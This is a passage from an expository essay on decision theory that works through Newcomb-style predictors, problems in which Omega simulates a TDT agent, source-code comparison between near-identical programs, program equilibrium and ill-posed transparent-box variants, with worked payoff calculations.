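Neal accepts this argument on two assumptions. The first is functionalism about consciousness, the view that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person's thinking would itself be conscious. If simulations were unconscious, the player would know that she wasn't one, and Neal would have her take both boxes. The second is that the copy cares what happens to the real player. A copy that cared only about itself would gain nothing by filling a box for someone else, so CDT would again recommend taking both. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which she is. A strictly selfish player could still reject the argument, because the copy's choice benefits a person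 the copy will never be.

Neal also thinks that only simulation could make a predictor almost perfect. A player's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes to mind, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and a predictor couldn't learn these things from general facts about people like her. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her, though a rougher copy might be good enough. Programs on digital computers are much easier to copy, but Neal leaves open whether the right choice for a program is also right for a human.

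### Simulations that are less than perfect

A predictor that is right only 75% of the time can also be a simulator. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the player and fills the box if the copy takes one box. On heads it fills the box at random. A one-boxer then finds the million three quarters of the time and a two-boxer one quarter of the time.

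There are two standard answers to how likely the player should think it is that she is the copy. Heads leads to one deliberation and tails leads to two, one by the real player and one by the copy. The "halfer" answer keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it equally between the real player and the copy, which gives 1/4. The "thirder" answer gives every expected deliberation equal weight, which gives 1/3. Either probability is high enough for CDT to recommend taking one box here, but the two answers can lead to different acts when the predictor is very weak.

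To get accuracy a, the predictor must simulate with probability m = 2a − 1. A thirder gives herself a probability of m/(1 + m) of being the copy and 1/(1 + m) of being real. For her, one-boxing is better when m × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so a must be above 0.5005, the same threshold as for choosing a strategy in advance. A halfer gives herself a probability of m/2 of being the copy, so for her one-boxing is better only when a is above about 0.5010. When a is between those two thresholds, she takes both boxes even though one-boxing is the better strategy.

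The match arises because thirders count each expected copy once when they add up the causal effects of an act. The total is therefore proportional to how much the payoff changes if the strategy shifts slightly towards that act. No small shift can improve the best strategy, so it also passes the causal test.

Does this work for every predictor? In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the answer depends on the smoothness of F, the function from the player's strategy to the probabilities of the predictor's responses:

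- If the predictor responds only to a fixed number of independent draws from the player's strategy, F is a polynomial with no negative coefficients. The player can treat those draws as simulations of herself, and CDT with thirder probabilities permits the best strategy.
- If F is merely continuous, simulation models with more and more draws can approximate it as closely as desired. Some sequence of strategies that CDT permits in those models approaches the best ones in the original problem.
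- If F is differentiable, the player needs no literal simulations. She gives each predictor a weight based on how strongly it responds to small changes in her strategy, and uses the weights to work out how likely she is to be "in" each one. The best strategy is again permitted.
- If F jumps, there are problems in which the method must fail. No theory of self-location can always permit the best strategy if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in situations that never occur.

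Self-locating beliefs make the best strategy defensible on causal grounds, but they don't lead a CDT player to it. In another of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice with no memory of the first time and must cooperate both times for it to count. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore gives herself a probability of 6/7 of being one of the six simulations. CDT then permits three strategies: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 to her), cooperating about 36% of the time (about 1.68), and cooperating about 88% of the time (about 2.19). The third is the best strategy available and the second is the worst.

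Neal finds that a player may also do best to randomize if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. In a simpler case, the predictor runs three exact copies of the player, each making its own random choices, and follows the majority. A player who takes both boxes with a small probability ε loses the million only if at least two copies take both boxes, which happens with probability about 3ε². She gains the extra $1,000 with probability ε. Her best ε is about 1 in 6,000, which earns her roughly eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

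The paper interprets "best in advance" evidentially, comparing what the player could expect if she learned that she had each strategy. Its appendix describes a predictor that relies on her genes, which belongs to the third model. Setting self-location aside, a CDT player who plans at any time after her birth would still choose two boxes, because no later commitment can change her genes.

### A predictor that goes by traits

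Neal's main examples involve no simulation and no futuristic technology. The predictor sorts people by ordinary traits, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It knows how often people in each group take one box, and forecasts accordingly. To be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, it may have to randomize. Neal works out the highest accuracy it can reach in some invented populations:

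| Share of population (share of that group taking one box) | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% (5%); 20% (55%) | 77.0% |
| 20% (80%); 30% (10%); 50% (70%) | 70.7% |
| 10% (40%); 90% (0%) | 94.1% |

The predictor could collect its data by showing a sample of people a faked track record and putting them through what they believe is the real problem. If it was less accurate than it had claimed, it would try again on new people with a lower claim, until its claimed and actual accuracy matched. Neal expects this to be expensive and ethically dubious, but not impossible.

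There is some evidence that people are predictable enough. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes Newcomb problem after a series of prisoner's dilemmas, and told them that a computer program had predicted their choice. The program did not exist, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have been right for 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

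For EDT to recommend one box, the player must also think that the accuracy applies to her. If she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, she already knows how likely the box is to be full, and her choice gives her no further evidence. If she doesn't know her group or anything else relevant, the overall accuracy does apply to her. In intermediate cases, how far it applies depends on what else she knows. In one of Neal's calculations with an overall accuracy of 70%, a player who knows that she belongs to a group making up 5% of the population should expect the predictor to be right about her 62% of the time, which is still far above the 50.05% threshold.

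Neal argues that she should take both boxes anyway, and he leads up to this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills the box for all players if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise for none. The player knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and finds both equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, her own choice changes those odds. On taking one box, she should put the probability that one-boxers are the majority at

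(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Yet within either population, everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice by arguing that they end up richer than two-boxers.

In the version with several groups, one-boxers are richer on average. In the first population in the table, they average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. Within each group, however, two-boxers average $1,000 more, because the predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller group and for 13.9% of the larger one, regardless of what they choose. One-boxers do better overall only because 73% of them belong to the smaller group, compared with 11% of two-boxers, and taking one box doesn't move a player into that group.

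Neal compares this to the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the player should smoke. He thinks people find Newcomb's problem harder because so many things might link the player's choice to the forecast. In his imaginary town of Norwegians and Italians, the link might be religion, family, library books or skill at bowling. He argues that a player who knew the exact connection would take both boxes, whatever it was, so she should also take both without knowing it.

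The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this step. He was replying to a similar argument by John Pollock, in which a gene determines the forecast and a test can reveal which variant the player has. Ahmed says that her act is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in them. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is false. Ahmed is right that the argument can't refute EDT on EDT's own terms. But the comparison within groups makes one-boxing look much less attractive here than against a predictor that reads strategies.

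A player who ranks strategies can agree with Neal. The predictor has no access to her strategy, so changing it doesn't change the forecast, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. FDT seems to lead to the same answer, because a table of group averages, like the smoking lesion, contains no accurate model of the player's decision function. But the averages come from other people's decisions. If many of those people used the same decision procedure as an FDT player, she would treat their choices as depending on the same function as hers, and one-boxing could become worthwhile again.

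### Where the arrows go

The differences are easier to see in a causal graph with a separate node for the player's strategy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses such graphs, with one node for what an agent does and another for the rule that produces it. In all three models, an arrow runs from the strategy to the act, and no arrow runs from the real player's act to the forecast.

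If the predictor reads the strategy, a second arrow leads from the strategy to the forecast. If it runs a copy, that arrow passes through the copy's act, and the player may be unsure which of the two acts is hers. If it predicts from traits, arrows lead from the traits to both her strategy and the forecast, but no arrow leads from the strategy to the forecast or back.

| Predictor | Forecast changes if someone alters only the real act | Forecast changes if someone alters the strategy in advance |
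|---|---|---|
| Reads the strategy | No | Yes |
| Runs a copy | No | Yes, if the copy has the altered strategy too |
| Goes by traits | No | No |

Assigning decision rules at random, as in the earlier experiment, would show which entry in the last column is right. A predictor that reads strategies would stay as accurate as before, while one that goes by height and birthplace would do no better than chance. A track record collected without such an experiment can't show which kind of predictor produced it, because either could have been right in, say, 77% of past cases. A player who knows only the record must therefore estimate how likely the forecast is to have depended on her strategy. With the usual prizes, and taking each forecast to be 77% accurate, a strategy of one-boxing gains an average of $539,000 if the forecast depended on her strategy and loses $1,000 if it didn't, so even a small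 chance that the predictor reads strategies favours one-boxing.

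## Problems that simulate a named decision theory

A predictor can also base its forecast on someone other than the player. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the LessWrong user drnickbone describes two problems in which Omega simulates a TDT agent, whoever is playing. TDT players do worse than everyone else in both. This is awkward for TDT's defenders, because the theory was meant to do well against predictors, and the payoffs seem to depend only on which boxes are picked, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

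### The two problems

Problem 1 uses Newcomb's boxes. Omega, which has always told the truth, tells the player that before she entered the room it simulated this problem with an agent running TDT in her place. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. The other box always holds $1,000. Omega doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

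A TDT player reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent will decide as she does, so she takes one box and wins $1,000,000, because taking both would win her only $1,000. Everyone else can reconstruct this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. Even an EDT player takes both, because she already knows what the opaque box contains and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

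The gap widens as the smaller prize approaches $1,000,000. With $999,999 in the second box, a TDT player still takes only the opaque box and wins $1,000,000, while the others win $1,999,999. Once the smaller prize exceeds $1,000,000, a TDT player takes both boxes, and so does the simulated agent. The opaque box is then empty, and everyone wins the same amount.

Problem 2 has ten numbered boxes. One contains $1,000,000, and a player who tries to take more than one box gets nothing. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the lowest-numbered one.

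Suppose a TDT player takes each box with some probability. The simulated agent uses the same probabilities, so the money is in the box she is least likely to take, and her chance of winning equals her probability of taking that box. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 0.1, so her best strategy is to make them equal, which gives her a 10% chance of winning, worth $100,000 on average. All ten boxes then tie and the money goes in box 1. She can work that out, but if she always took box 1, the simulated agent would do the same and the money would be in box 2. Any other player takes box 1 and wins. With n boxes, a TDT player's best chance is 1/n, while the others still win every time.

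The gap in Problem 2 depends on the rule for ties. If Omega broke ties at random, nobody could tell where the money was and every player would have a 10% chance. Omega must also be able to recognize a tie. It could do so by analysing the simulated agent's code, but if it only counted choices over, say, a billion runs, chance would determine the least popular box and nobody could predict it. In reply, drnickbone suggests that Omega could treat boxes as tied when their counts don't differ significantly. A TDT player could then choose box 1 very slightly more often than the others without breaking the tie, and win slightly more than 10% of the time.

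Whether these losses matter in practice depends on how often a player would meet such problems, a question drnickbone also raises. Against a perfect predictor in Newcomb's ordinary problem, a TDT player wins $999,000 more than a CDT player. In Problem 1 she wins $1,000 less, so a CDT player would win more overall only if they faced it more than 999 times for every ordinary Newcomb problem. In Problem 2 she wins $900,000 less on average, so a CDT player would win more overall even if they faced it only slightly more often than Newcomb's problem.

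### Two ways to compare the options

The payoffs in Problem 1 look just like Newcomb's, except that the columns now refer to the simulated agent's choice instead of a forecast of the player's own:

| | Simulated agent takes one box | Simulated agent takes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A player who lets her own choice and the simulated one vary together compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, and prefers taking one box by $999,000. If she holds the simulated choice fixed, she compares cells within a column and prefers taking both boxes by $1,000.

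TDT prescribes the diagonal comparison for its followers. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes the theory as one instruction, to choose as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. The simulated TDT agent and the TDT player carry out the same computation, so a player following this instruction imagines both choices changing. A CDT player carries out a different computation, so even if she followed the instruction for this one choice, she would have no reason to imagine the simulated agent's choice changing.

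A TDT player cannot do better by holding the simulated choice fixed, as other players do, because the simulated agent follows whatever reasoning TDT prescribes. If TDT prescribed comparing cells within a column, the simulated agent would take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and the player would win $1,000. She cannot reach the $1,001,000 cell because it requires two agents with the same program and the same information to choose differently.

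No other player would win more than $1,000 either, so she would no longer do worse than anyone. The same happens if Omega simulates a CDT agent that takes both boxes. No player does better than a CDT player in that version of Problem 1, but a CDT player wins a thousandth of what a TDT player wins in the original. A theory could therefore avoid being outperformed by causing the players who follow it to win little.

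A world program shows what the strategy model leaves open here. Let `s` be the player's choice and `sim` the simulated agent's:

```
def world(s, sim):
    opaque = 1000000 if sim == "one box" else 0
    extra = 1000 if s == "two boxes" else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

If the simulation counts as another call to the player's strategy s, the outcome is `world(s, s)`, which is highest when s takes one box. If the simulated choice is a constant c, the outcome is `world(s, c)`, which is highest when s takes two boxes, whatever c is. A theory of strategies will find the best s in either case, but it doesn't determine which function describes the player's situation. Whoever writes the world program has to decide that first, as with the predictor that contains a disguised copy of the player's code.

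The answer seems clear enough for a player whose program is exactly the one Omega simulated, at least if she accepts that copies with the same information must choose alike. It is less clear for a player who follows the same theory using a slightly different program. If she supposes, by analogy with Schwarz's reading of FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that A is the right choice according to TDT, her supposition covers every TDT agent, whatever their program. But if she supposes only that her own program returns A, another TDT agent's choice may stay the same. The two suppositions lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor models her, but they can lead to different choices in Problem 1.

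The argument that copies must choose alike also requires the simulated agent to have the same information as the real player. An agent that knew it was simulated could take one box for the real player's benefit, and the real player could then take both and win $1,001,000. Omega's announcement as quoted would be false if the simulated agent heard it, unless Omega had run an earlier simulation, so drnickbone proposes adding a disclaimer that the listener may be one of the simulations.

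One reader tried to defend TDT by counting the simulated agent's money too. The simulated agent and the real TDT player each win $1,000,000, for a total of $2,000,000, while a CDT player wins only $1,001,000 and gains nothing from the simulated agent's prize. But Omega can stop the simulation as soon as the agent has chosen, before it receives anything. A TDT player who cares only about real money still wins $1,000 less than a CDT player.

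### When a coin decides whom Omega simulates

In Problem 1, a player who doesn't follow TDT can be sure that she isn't the simulated agent. A variant in the comments under *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives CDT and TDT the same chance of being simulated. Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box.

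If CDT agents take both boxes and TDT agents take one, the opaque box is full exactly when the coin lands tails. A TDT player therefore wins ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 on average. A CDT player has the same chance of winning the million and always gets the $1,000 in the other box, so she averages $501,000. The comment mistakenly gives her average as $500,500.

TDT players can't close the gap by behaving like CDT players. If they did, the opaque box would be empty on tails as well as heads, and followers of both theories would win $1,000. Call the theories A and B and suppose that each can prescribe either choice. A player who follows A then wins, on average:

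| | B prescribes one box | B prescribes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A prescribes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| A prescribes two boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever B prescribes, A's followers win $499,000 more if A prescribes one box than if it prescribes two. But if the theories disagree, followers of the one that prescribes two boxes win $1,000 more than followers of the other. So CDT beats TDT in this variant only because TDT prescribes one box, and CDT's followers would win $499,000 more if CDT did too. Anyone judging the theories by how much their followers win should give more weight to the $499,000 than to the $1,000.

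The calculation also assumes that CDT players take two boxes, and in this variant that isn't certain. On heads, Omega simulates a CDT agent, so a CDT player can no longer be sure that she is real. If she is a thirder, she gives herself a one in three chance of being the simulated agent. If she also cares about what the real player wins, she values one-boxing over two-boxing at

⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

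CDT would then recommend taking one box for causal reasons, and followers of both theories would win $1,000,000 every time. The $501,000 figure applies to a CDT player who is certain that she is outside the simulation, or who doesn't care what happens inside it.

### A recipe that works against any theory

Problems like these can be built against any decision theory, not just TDT. In the comments, a reader generalizes Problem 2 to an arbitrary theory X. Omega simulates an agent following X on the ten-box problem and puts the prize in the box that this agent is least likely to take, using the same rule for ties. A player who follows X has at most a 10% chance of getting the prize. A player who follows some other theory Y can simulate X herself, find out where the prize is and take it.

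The recipe works only if the simulated agent arrives at some choice, which is not guaranteed for every theory, and if Y's follower has enough computing power to simulate X or a shortcut for working out the result. Against TDT the shortcut is easy, since a few lines of reasoning lead to equal probabilities and therefore to box 1. The follower's choice must also be independent of the simulated agent's, so Y cannot be X under another name.

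Problem 1 is less general, because it works against a theory only if that theory's followers take one box when Omega simulates one of them. EDT is vulnerable if Omega simulates an EDT agent, because each EDT player will treat her own choice as evidence about the simulated agent's choice. A theory that prescribes taking both boxes is not vulnerable, although its followers win only $1,000.

Patching a theory doesn't protect it from the recipe, because the recipe also works on the patched theory. Suppose a programmer adds an exception to TDT, so that an agent takes box 1 when offered ten boxes on the basis of a simulation of plain TDT. The patched theory wins that problem, but Omega can then simulate the patched theory, and its followers are back to a 10% chance. One reader compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic has a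 sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that sentence as an axiom produces a new system with another undecidable sentence. Other readers were less sure that the two arguments have the same structure, but the recipe doesn't depend on the analogy.

If the recipe's conditions hold, every theory has a ten-box problem on which its followers do worse than someone else, so no theory is best on every problem of this kind. Losing one of these problems is therefore not a reason to prefer another theory, and there may still be a best theory for some narrower class of problems.

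The other players have an advantage because the problem's description names TDT. If Omega instead simulates whoever is actually playing, every player faces the same difficulty that TDT players faced, and none can do better than 10%. A simpler example from the comments puts $100 in whichever of two boxes a simulation of the player didn't choose. A player who can randomize unpredictably wins half the time, and no rival theory would help her win more often.

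### Strategies that compare source code

The phrase "an agent running TDT" is vague because many different programs could implement the theory. Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* considered a player who runs "TDT-prime", a program that differs from the simulated one only in some irrelevant way. If she notices the difference, she may conclude that she isn't the simulated agent and safely take both boxes.

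One reader proposed building this into the theory by having it output a strategy. The strategy can have the player compare her code with the simulated code, byte by byte, before she chooses. Another reader illustrated the idea with two TDT players, Alice and Bob. Their programs are identical except for a comment that labels one "Alice" and the other "Bob" and has no effect when the program runs. Both players can read their own code, and Omega announces that it simulated Alice's.

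The simulated agent and the real Alice both find an exact match, while Bob finds a mismatch. A strategy for Problem 1 therefore has two entries, which gives four possible strategies that don't randomize:

| On a match | On a mismatch | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $1,000 | $0 |
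| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The strategy in the second row is best for Bob and as good as any for Alice. Bob's choice doesn't affect the simulated agent, which uses only the first column. If TDT players ignored irrelevant comments, they would choose between the first and last rows, and Bob would miss out on $1,000 that he could have had at no cost to anyone.

This is Dai's solution for the two copies with different labels, except that the player's own code serves as the label. Her observations must therefore include her code. Without it, Alice and Bob would see the same announcement and have to make the same choice.

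If players can compare code, Problem 1 disadvantages only those running the exact program that Omega simulated, instead of every TDT player. In Problem 2, if Omega simulated Alice's program, she has a 10% chance of winning, while Bob works out that she will randomize equally, so he takes box 1 and wins. But Omega could just as easily have simulated Bob. As drnickbone points out, each version of TDT still has a problem on which it does worse than CDT and all the other versions of TDT.

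### Would such players cooperate?

A second worry of drnickbone's is that TDT players may stop cooperating with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they learn to treat small differences in code as a reason to choose independently. They would become *CliqueBots*, programs that cooperate only with their exact copies.

This worry arises naturally in games where programs can read each other. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, explains how such games work. Each player submits a program that will choose for her. That alone changes little, since a program that loops ten times and then cooperates has the same effect as one that cooperates immediately. The important change is that each program also receives the other's source code as input and can use it to decide whether to cooperate.

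A CliqueBot checks only whether the other program's source code exactly matches its own, and cooperates if it does. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma between identical agents (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other), two identical CliqueBots get 2 each, but they get only 1 each if their code differs by a single character in a comment. In a large population with ten equally common versions of the program, a CliqueBot meets its own version a tenth of the time and averages 1.1. Programs that could recognize all ten versions would average 2.

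The reader who introduced Alice and Bob argued that they could still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each sees that the other's code is the same as their own apart from a comment. If both reduce what they see to "the other player is identical to me except for a comment", they have the same algorithm and the same input, so they must make the same choice. They realize this and cooperate.

Another reader objected that Bob sees the same code in both problems, so he can't consistently treat Alice's choice as linked to his own in the Prisoner's Dilemma but independent of it in Problem 1. The reader added that an AI shouldn't look for excuses to call Alice different whenever that is useful.

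Alice's code is the same in both problems, but her situation is different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob is looking at Alice, who is looking at Bob. In Problem 1, he is looking at a simulated Alice who has been told that Omega simulated Alice, so she is looking at an exact match for herself. Two players can use identical reasoning and still choose differently because they face different problems. The objector eventually accepted this.

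In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob both look up the same strategy entry, the one for an opponent whose code differs only in a comment. If the entry is "cooperate", they get 2 each, and if it is "defect", they get 1 each. In Problem 1, the simulated agent looks up the entry for a match and Bob looks up the entry for a mismatch, and a strategy can set these separately. Under a single strategy, Bob can therefore cooperate with Alice in the Prisoner's Dilemma and take both boxes in Problem 1.

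This assumes that Alice and Bob don't use their names to break the symmetry. With the payoffs above they have no reason to, because if Alice defects and Bob cooperates they average 1.5, less than the 2 they get if both cooperate. If a lone defector got 5, however, that strategy would average 2.5, and a player who chose the strategy with the highest average would leave Bob with nothing so that Alice could get 5. In Problem 1 using the name is harmless because Bob's extra $1,000 doesn't reduce what Alice gets.

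A more practical difficulty is how the players recognize each other. Checking for an exact copy is trivial, but recognizing a near-copy may not be. One reader imagined a version of TDT that converts all the dollar amounts into yen before choosing. Its code is different, but a TDT player should be able to prove that it will make the same choice she does. The same reader then imagined a version that behaves like TDT unless a walrus is nearby. This program has a different strategy from TDT but makes the same choice whenever no walrus is present. To recognize this, a player would have to prove that the two programs will give the same answer to the problem in front of her before she knows what that answer is. The reader thought this would be extremely hard in general, though much easier when the programs are the same. The Alice and Bob example avoids this difficulty because the two programs differ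 only in a comment.

### When the player can't see the simulated code

Comparing code works only if Omega reveals the code it simulated. drnickbone discusses such strategies in a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012), and points out in the original thread that slight changes to the problem block them. Omega could announce only that the simulated agent followed TDT, or describe how it chose the program. Alice and Bob then have nothing to compare their code with. Neither can rule out being the simulated agent, so both take one box and win $1,000,000, while a CDT player wins $1,001,000 as before.

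Omega could also reveal a little about the code without showing it. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, Omega picks a program at random from all programs up to a certain length in a fixed programming language, and the player's program receives only "YES" or "NO" as an honest answer to a question about source code. Such an answer would be enough for Bob in Problem 1 if the question were whether his code matched the simulated code.

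Another approach is to look for signs of being simulated. One reader suggested a program that takes one box if it finds such signs and both boxes otherwise, and proposed checking star maps, satellites and the rate at which cosmic rays corrupt the computer's memory. If the check worked, Omega would see the simulated agent take one box and fill it, and the real player would then take both. drnickbone replied that Omega is supposed to have enough computing power to simulate the surroundings too, and that the player usually sits in a sealed room where she can't see the stars. A player may also have spent her whole life in a simulation without knowing it.

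In Problem 2, TDT players can improve their odds without detecting anything. Suppose a random bit in each player's code fixes in advance whether she always takes box 1 or box 2, with half the players taking each. If the simulated agent takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie at probability zero and the money goes in box 2. If it takes box 2, the money goes in box 1. A TDT player wins whenever her box differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. This raises her chance from 10% to 50%, and a CDT player who doesn't know which box the simulated agent takes can't do better than 50% either.

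Omega can defeat the favourite-number strategy too. If it reveals the simulated agent's favourite, every other player knows which box to take, and TDT players with the same favourite know that taking their favourite will fail. Omega could also run its simulations from a point before the random bit is set. Over many runs, the simulated agent takes box 1 half the time and box 2 half the time, so boxes 3 to 10 tie at zero and the money goes in box 3. TDT players who stick to their favourites then never win, while anyone else who knows about the scheme always wins. Favourite numbers help only if the simulated agent already has one and Omega keeps it secret.

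drnickbone also gave versions of both problems that don't mention TDT at all. In the new Problem 2, Omega samples agents from its best projections of the future and puts the money in the box that they are least likely to take. The idea is that if most future agents follow TDT and randomize equally, a CDT player can still take box 1 and win. But this is less secure than the original. If even a small share of the sampled agents reason like that CDT player and take box 1, it becomes the most popular box and the money goes elsewhere. The advice to take box 1 works only if the agents who follow it have no effect on the sample.

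The new Problem 1 is more robust. Omega draws a program from a known distribution over the complete source codes of decision-making agents, simulates it on this same problem, and fills the opaque box if it takes one box. Let L be the probability that Omega draws a program whose choice is linked to the player's, and let G be the probability that it draws some other program that takes one box. Her expected payoffs are

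- for one box, $1,000,000 × (L + G);
- for two boxes, $1,000,000 × G + $1,000.

She should therefore take one box whenever L is above 0.001, and L depends on which programs she counts as linked to her own. Suppose a million equally likely variants of TDT together make up 60% of the distribution, and all the other programs take both boxes. If each TDT player counts only exact copies, L is 0.0000006, so one-boxing adds an average of 60 cents to the opaque box and gives up $1,000. They all take both boxes, the opaque box is always empty, and everyone wins $1,000. If they count all the variants, L is 0.6, so they all take one box and win an average of $600,000 each, while CDT players average $601,000. Bob earned an extra $1,000 by setting himself apart from Alice when he could see her code, but if every TDT player set themselves apart from the other variants here, each would win $599,000 less.

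## When the description fixes no outcome

Comparing what different players win makes sense only if the problem's description determines what happens to each of them. In the strategy model, the world W must return exactly one outcome for every strategy, or one probability distribution over outcomes if chance is involved. A problem that fails this requirement is *ill-posed*. For a given strategy, its description may fit no outcome, fit several, or omit a detail that the outcome depends on.

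### Transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is easy to state in an ill-posed way. In Gary Drescher's version, the predictor fills the second box if the player *would* take one box on seeing it full. In some other versions, the predictor fills it if she *will in fact* take one box. The two rules sound alike, but under the second, her act depends on whether she sees the box full, which depends on a forecast of that act.

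Suppose she would take two boxes if she saw the second box full and one if she saw it empty. Then neither possibility fits the second rule. If the box is full, she takes both, so the predictor should have left it empty. If it is empty, she takes one, so the predictor should have filled it. If she would instead take one box when she saw it full and two when she saw it empty, either possibility fits.

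| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Payoff if the predictor goes by what she would do on seeing it full | Payoff if the predictor goes by what she in fact does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $0 | No outcome |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the second rule, her strategy assigns an act to each possible forecast. An outcome requires a *fixed point*, which is a forecast that matches the act her strategy assigns to it. A strategy that ignores the second box has one fixed point, a strategy of doing what was forecast has two, and a strategy of doing the opposite has none.

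Neal calls such scenarios "not entirely coherent" and notes that the forecast here causally affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem. The same difficulty arises in a variant by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the player opens the opaque box, takes whatever is inside, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

Allowing the predictor some errors doesn't help. Suppose the description says that the second box is full in 99% of cases where the player takes one box and empty in 99% of cases where she takes two. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that a player who always does the opposite of the forecast falsifies this too. If the figure must be exactly 99%, a player who always follows the forecast also falsifies it, because the predictor is never wrong about her. If the figure only has to be at least 99%,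 her strategy is consistent with any probability that the box is full.

One remedy, which the same paper attributes to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, is to ban strategies that falsify the forecast. If the ban also covers the strategy with two outcomes, only the two strategies that ignore the second box remain, and the problem becomes Newcomb's original one. The paper's preferred remedy is to make the forecast depend on the player's decision rule, which is her strategy, instead of on her act. In a causal graph, forecasting the act creates a loop, since the act also depends on what the player sees. Forecasting the rule avoids this loop. Drescher's version is a special case in which the predictor consults one entry of the rule.

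Drescher's version also remains well-posed with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts her response to a full box 99% of the time, taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty earns her $990,010 on average. That is $10 more than always taking one box, because she collects the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

The choice of remedy can change which strategy is best. Under Drescher's rule, the predictor in effect fills the box whenever filling it would prove correct, and otherwise leaves it empty. One could also complete the ambiguous description the other way, so that the predictor leaves the box empty whenever that would prove correct, and otherwise fills it. The predictor would then be forecasting what the player does on seeing an *empty* box. A player who takes one box on seeing it empty and two on seeing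 it full would find it full and leave with $1,001,000, more than any other strategy earns, although this strategy had no outcome under the ambiguous description.

### A problem that contains its own solution

The difficulty seems worse in Problem 1 from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, where Omega fills the opaque box if a simulated TDT agent takes one box. Omega simulated "this problem as presented to an agent running TDT", so TDT's recommendation is part of the problem the player is using TDT to solve. One reader doubted that anyone could tell from the English description whether this "fixed-point formulation" had a solution. The reader compared it with Gödel's work on self-reference. Gödel couldn't simply assume that a system of proofs could refer to itself, so he had to construct a way for it to do so before he could use self-reference in a proof.

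Another reader replied that, given a program for the agent, one could write a program for Omega and the boxes. The agent isn't told its own output in advance, so both the simulation and the real choice can finish in finite time. Such a program might look like this:

```
def problem_1(player):
    sim = tdt(TEXT)      # TEXT is the source code of problem_1
    opaque = 1000000 if sim == "one box" else 0
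    choice = player(TEXT)
    return opaque + (1000 if choice == "two boxes" else 0)
```

No line needs a result that a later line produces. The function `tdt` receives the text of the problem, which mentions `tdt`, but it doesn't receive the contents of the box. The standard technique for writing a program that contains its own source code supplies the explicit construction that the first reader wanted.

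The program returns an amount only if `tdt` and `player` both halt. If `tdt` tried to find the payoffs by running `TEXT`, it would call itself on the same text without end. The agents that readers had in mind instead search for proofs about what the program returns, without running it. When someone asked how anyone knew that such an agent would halt, the reply was that several formal versions of UDT already came with proofs that they halt and choose correctly. Those proofs settle the question for those versions but not for TDT, and nobody in the thread could point to a finished TDT program.

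The objection is harder to dismiss for a theory that receives W as a finished function instead of as text. If c is the simulated agent's choice, the player's world is `world(s, c)`, with c constant. But c is itself what the theory T recommends in that world, so the writer of the problem has to solve

c = T(world(·, c)).

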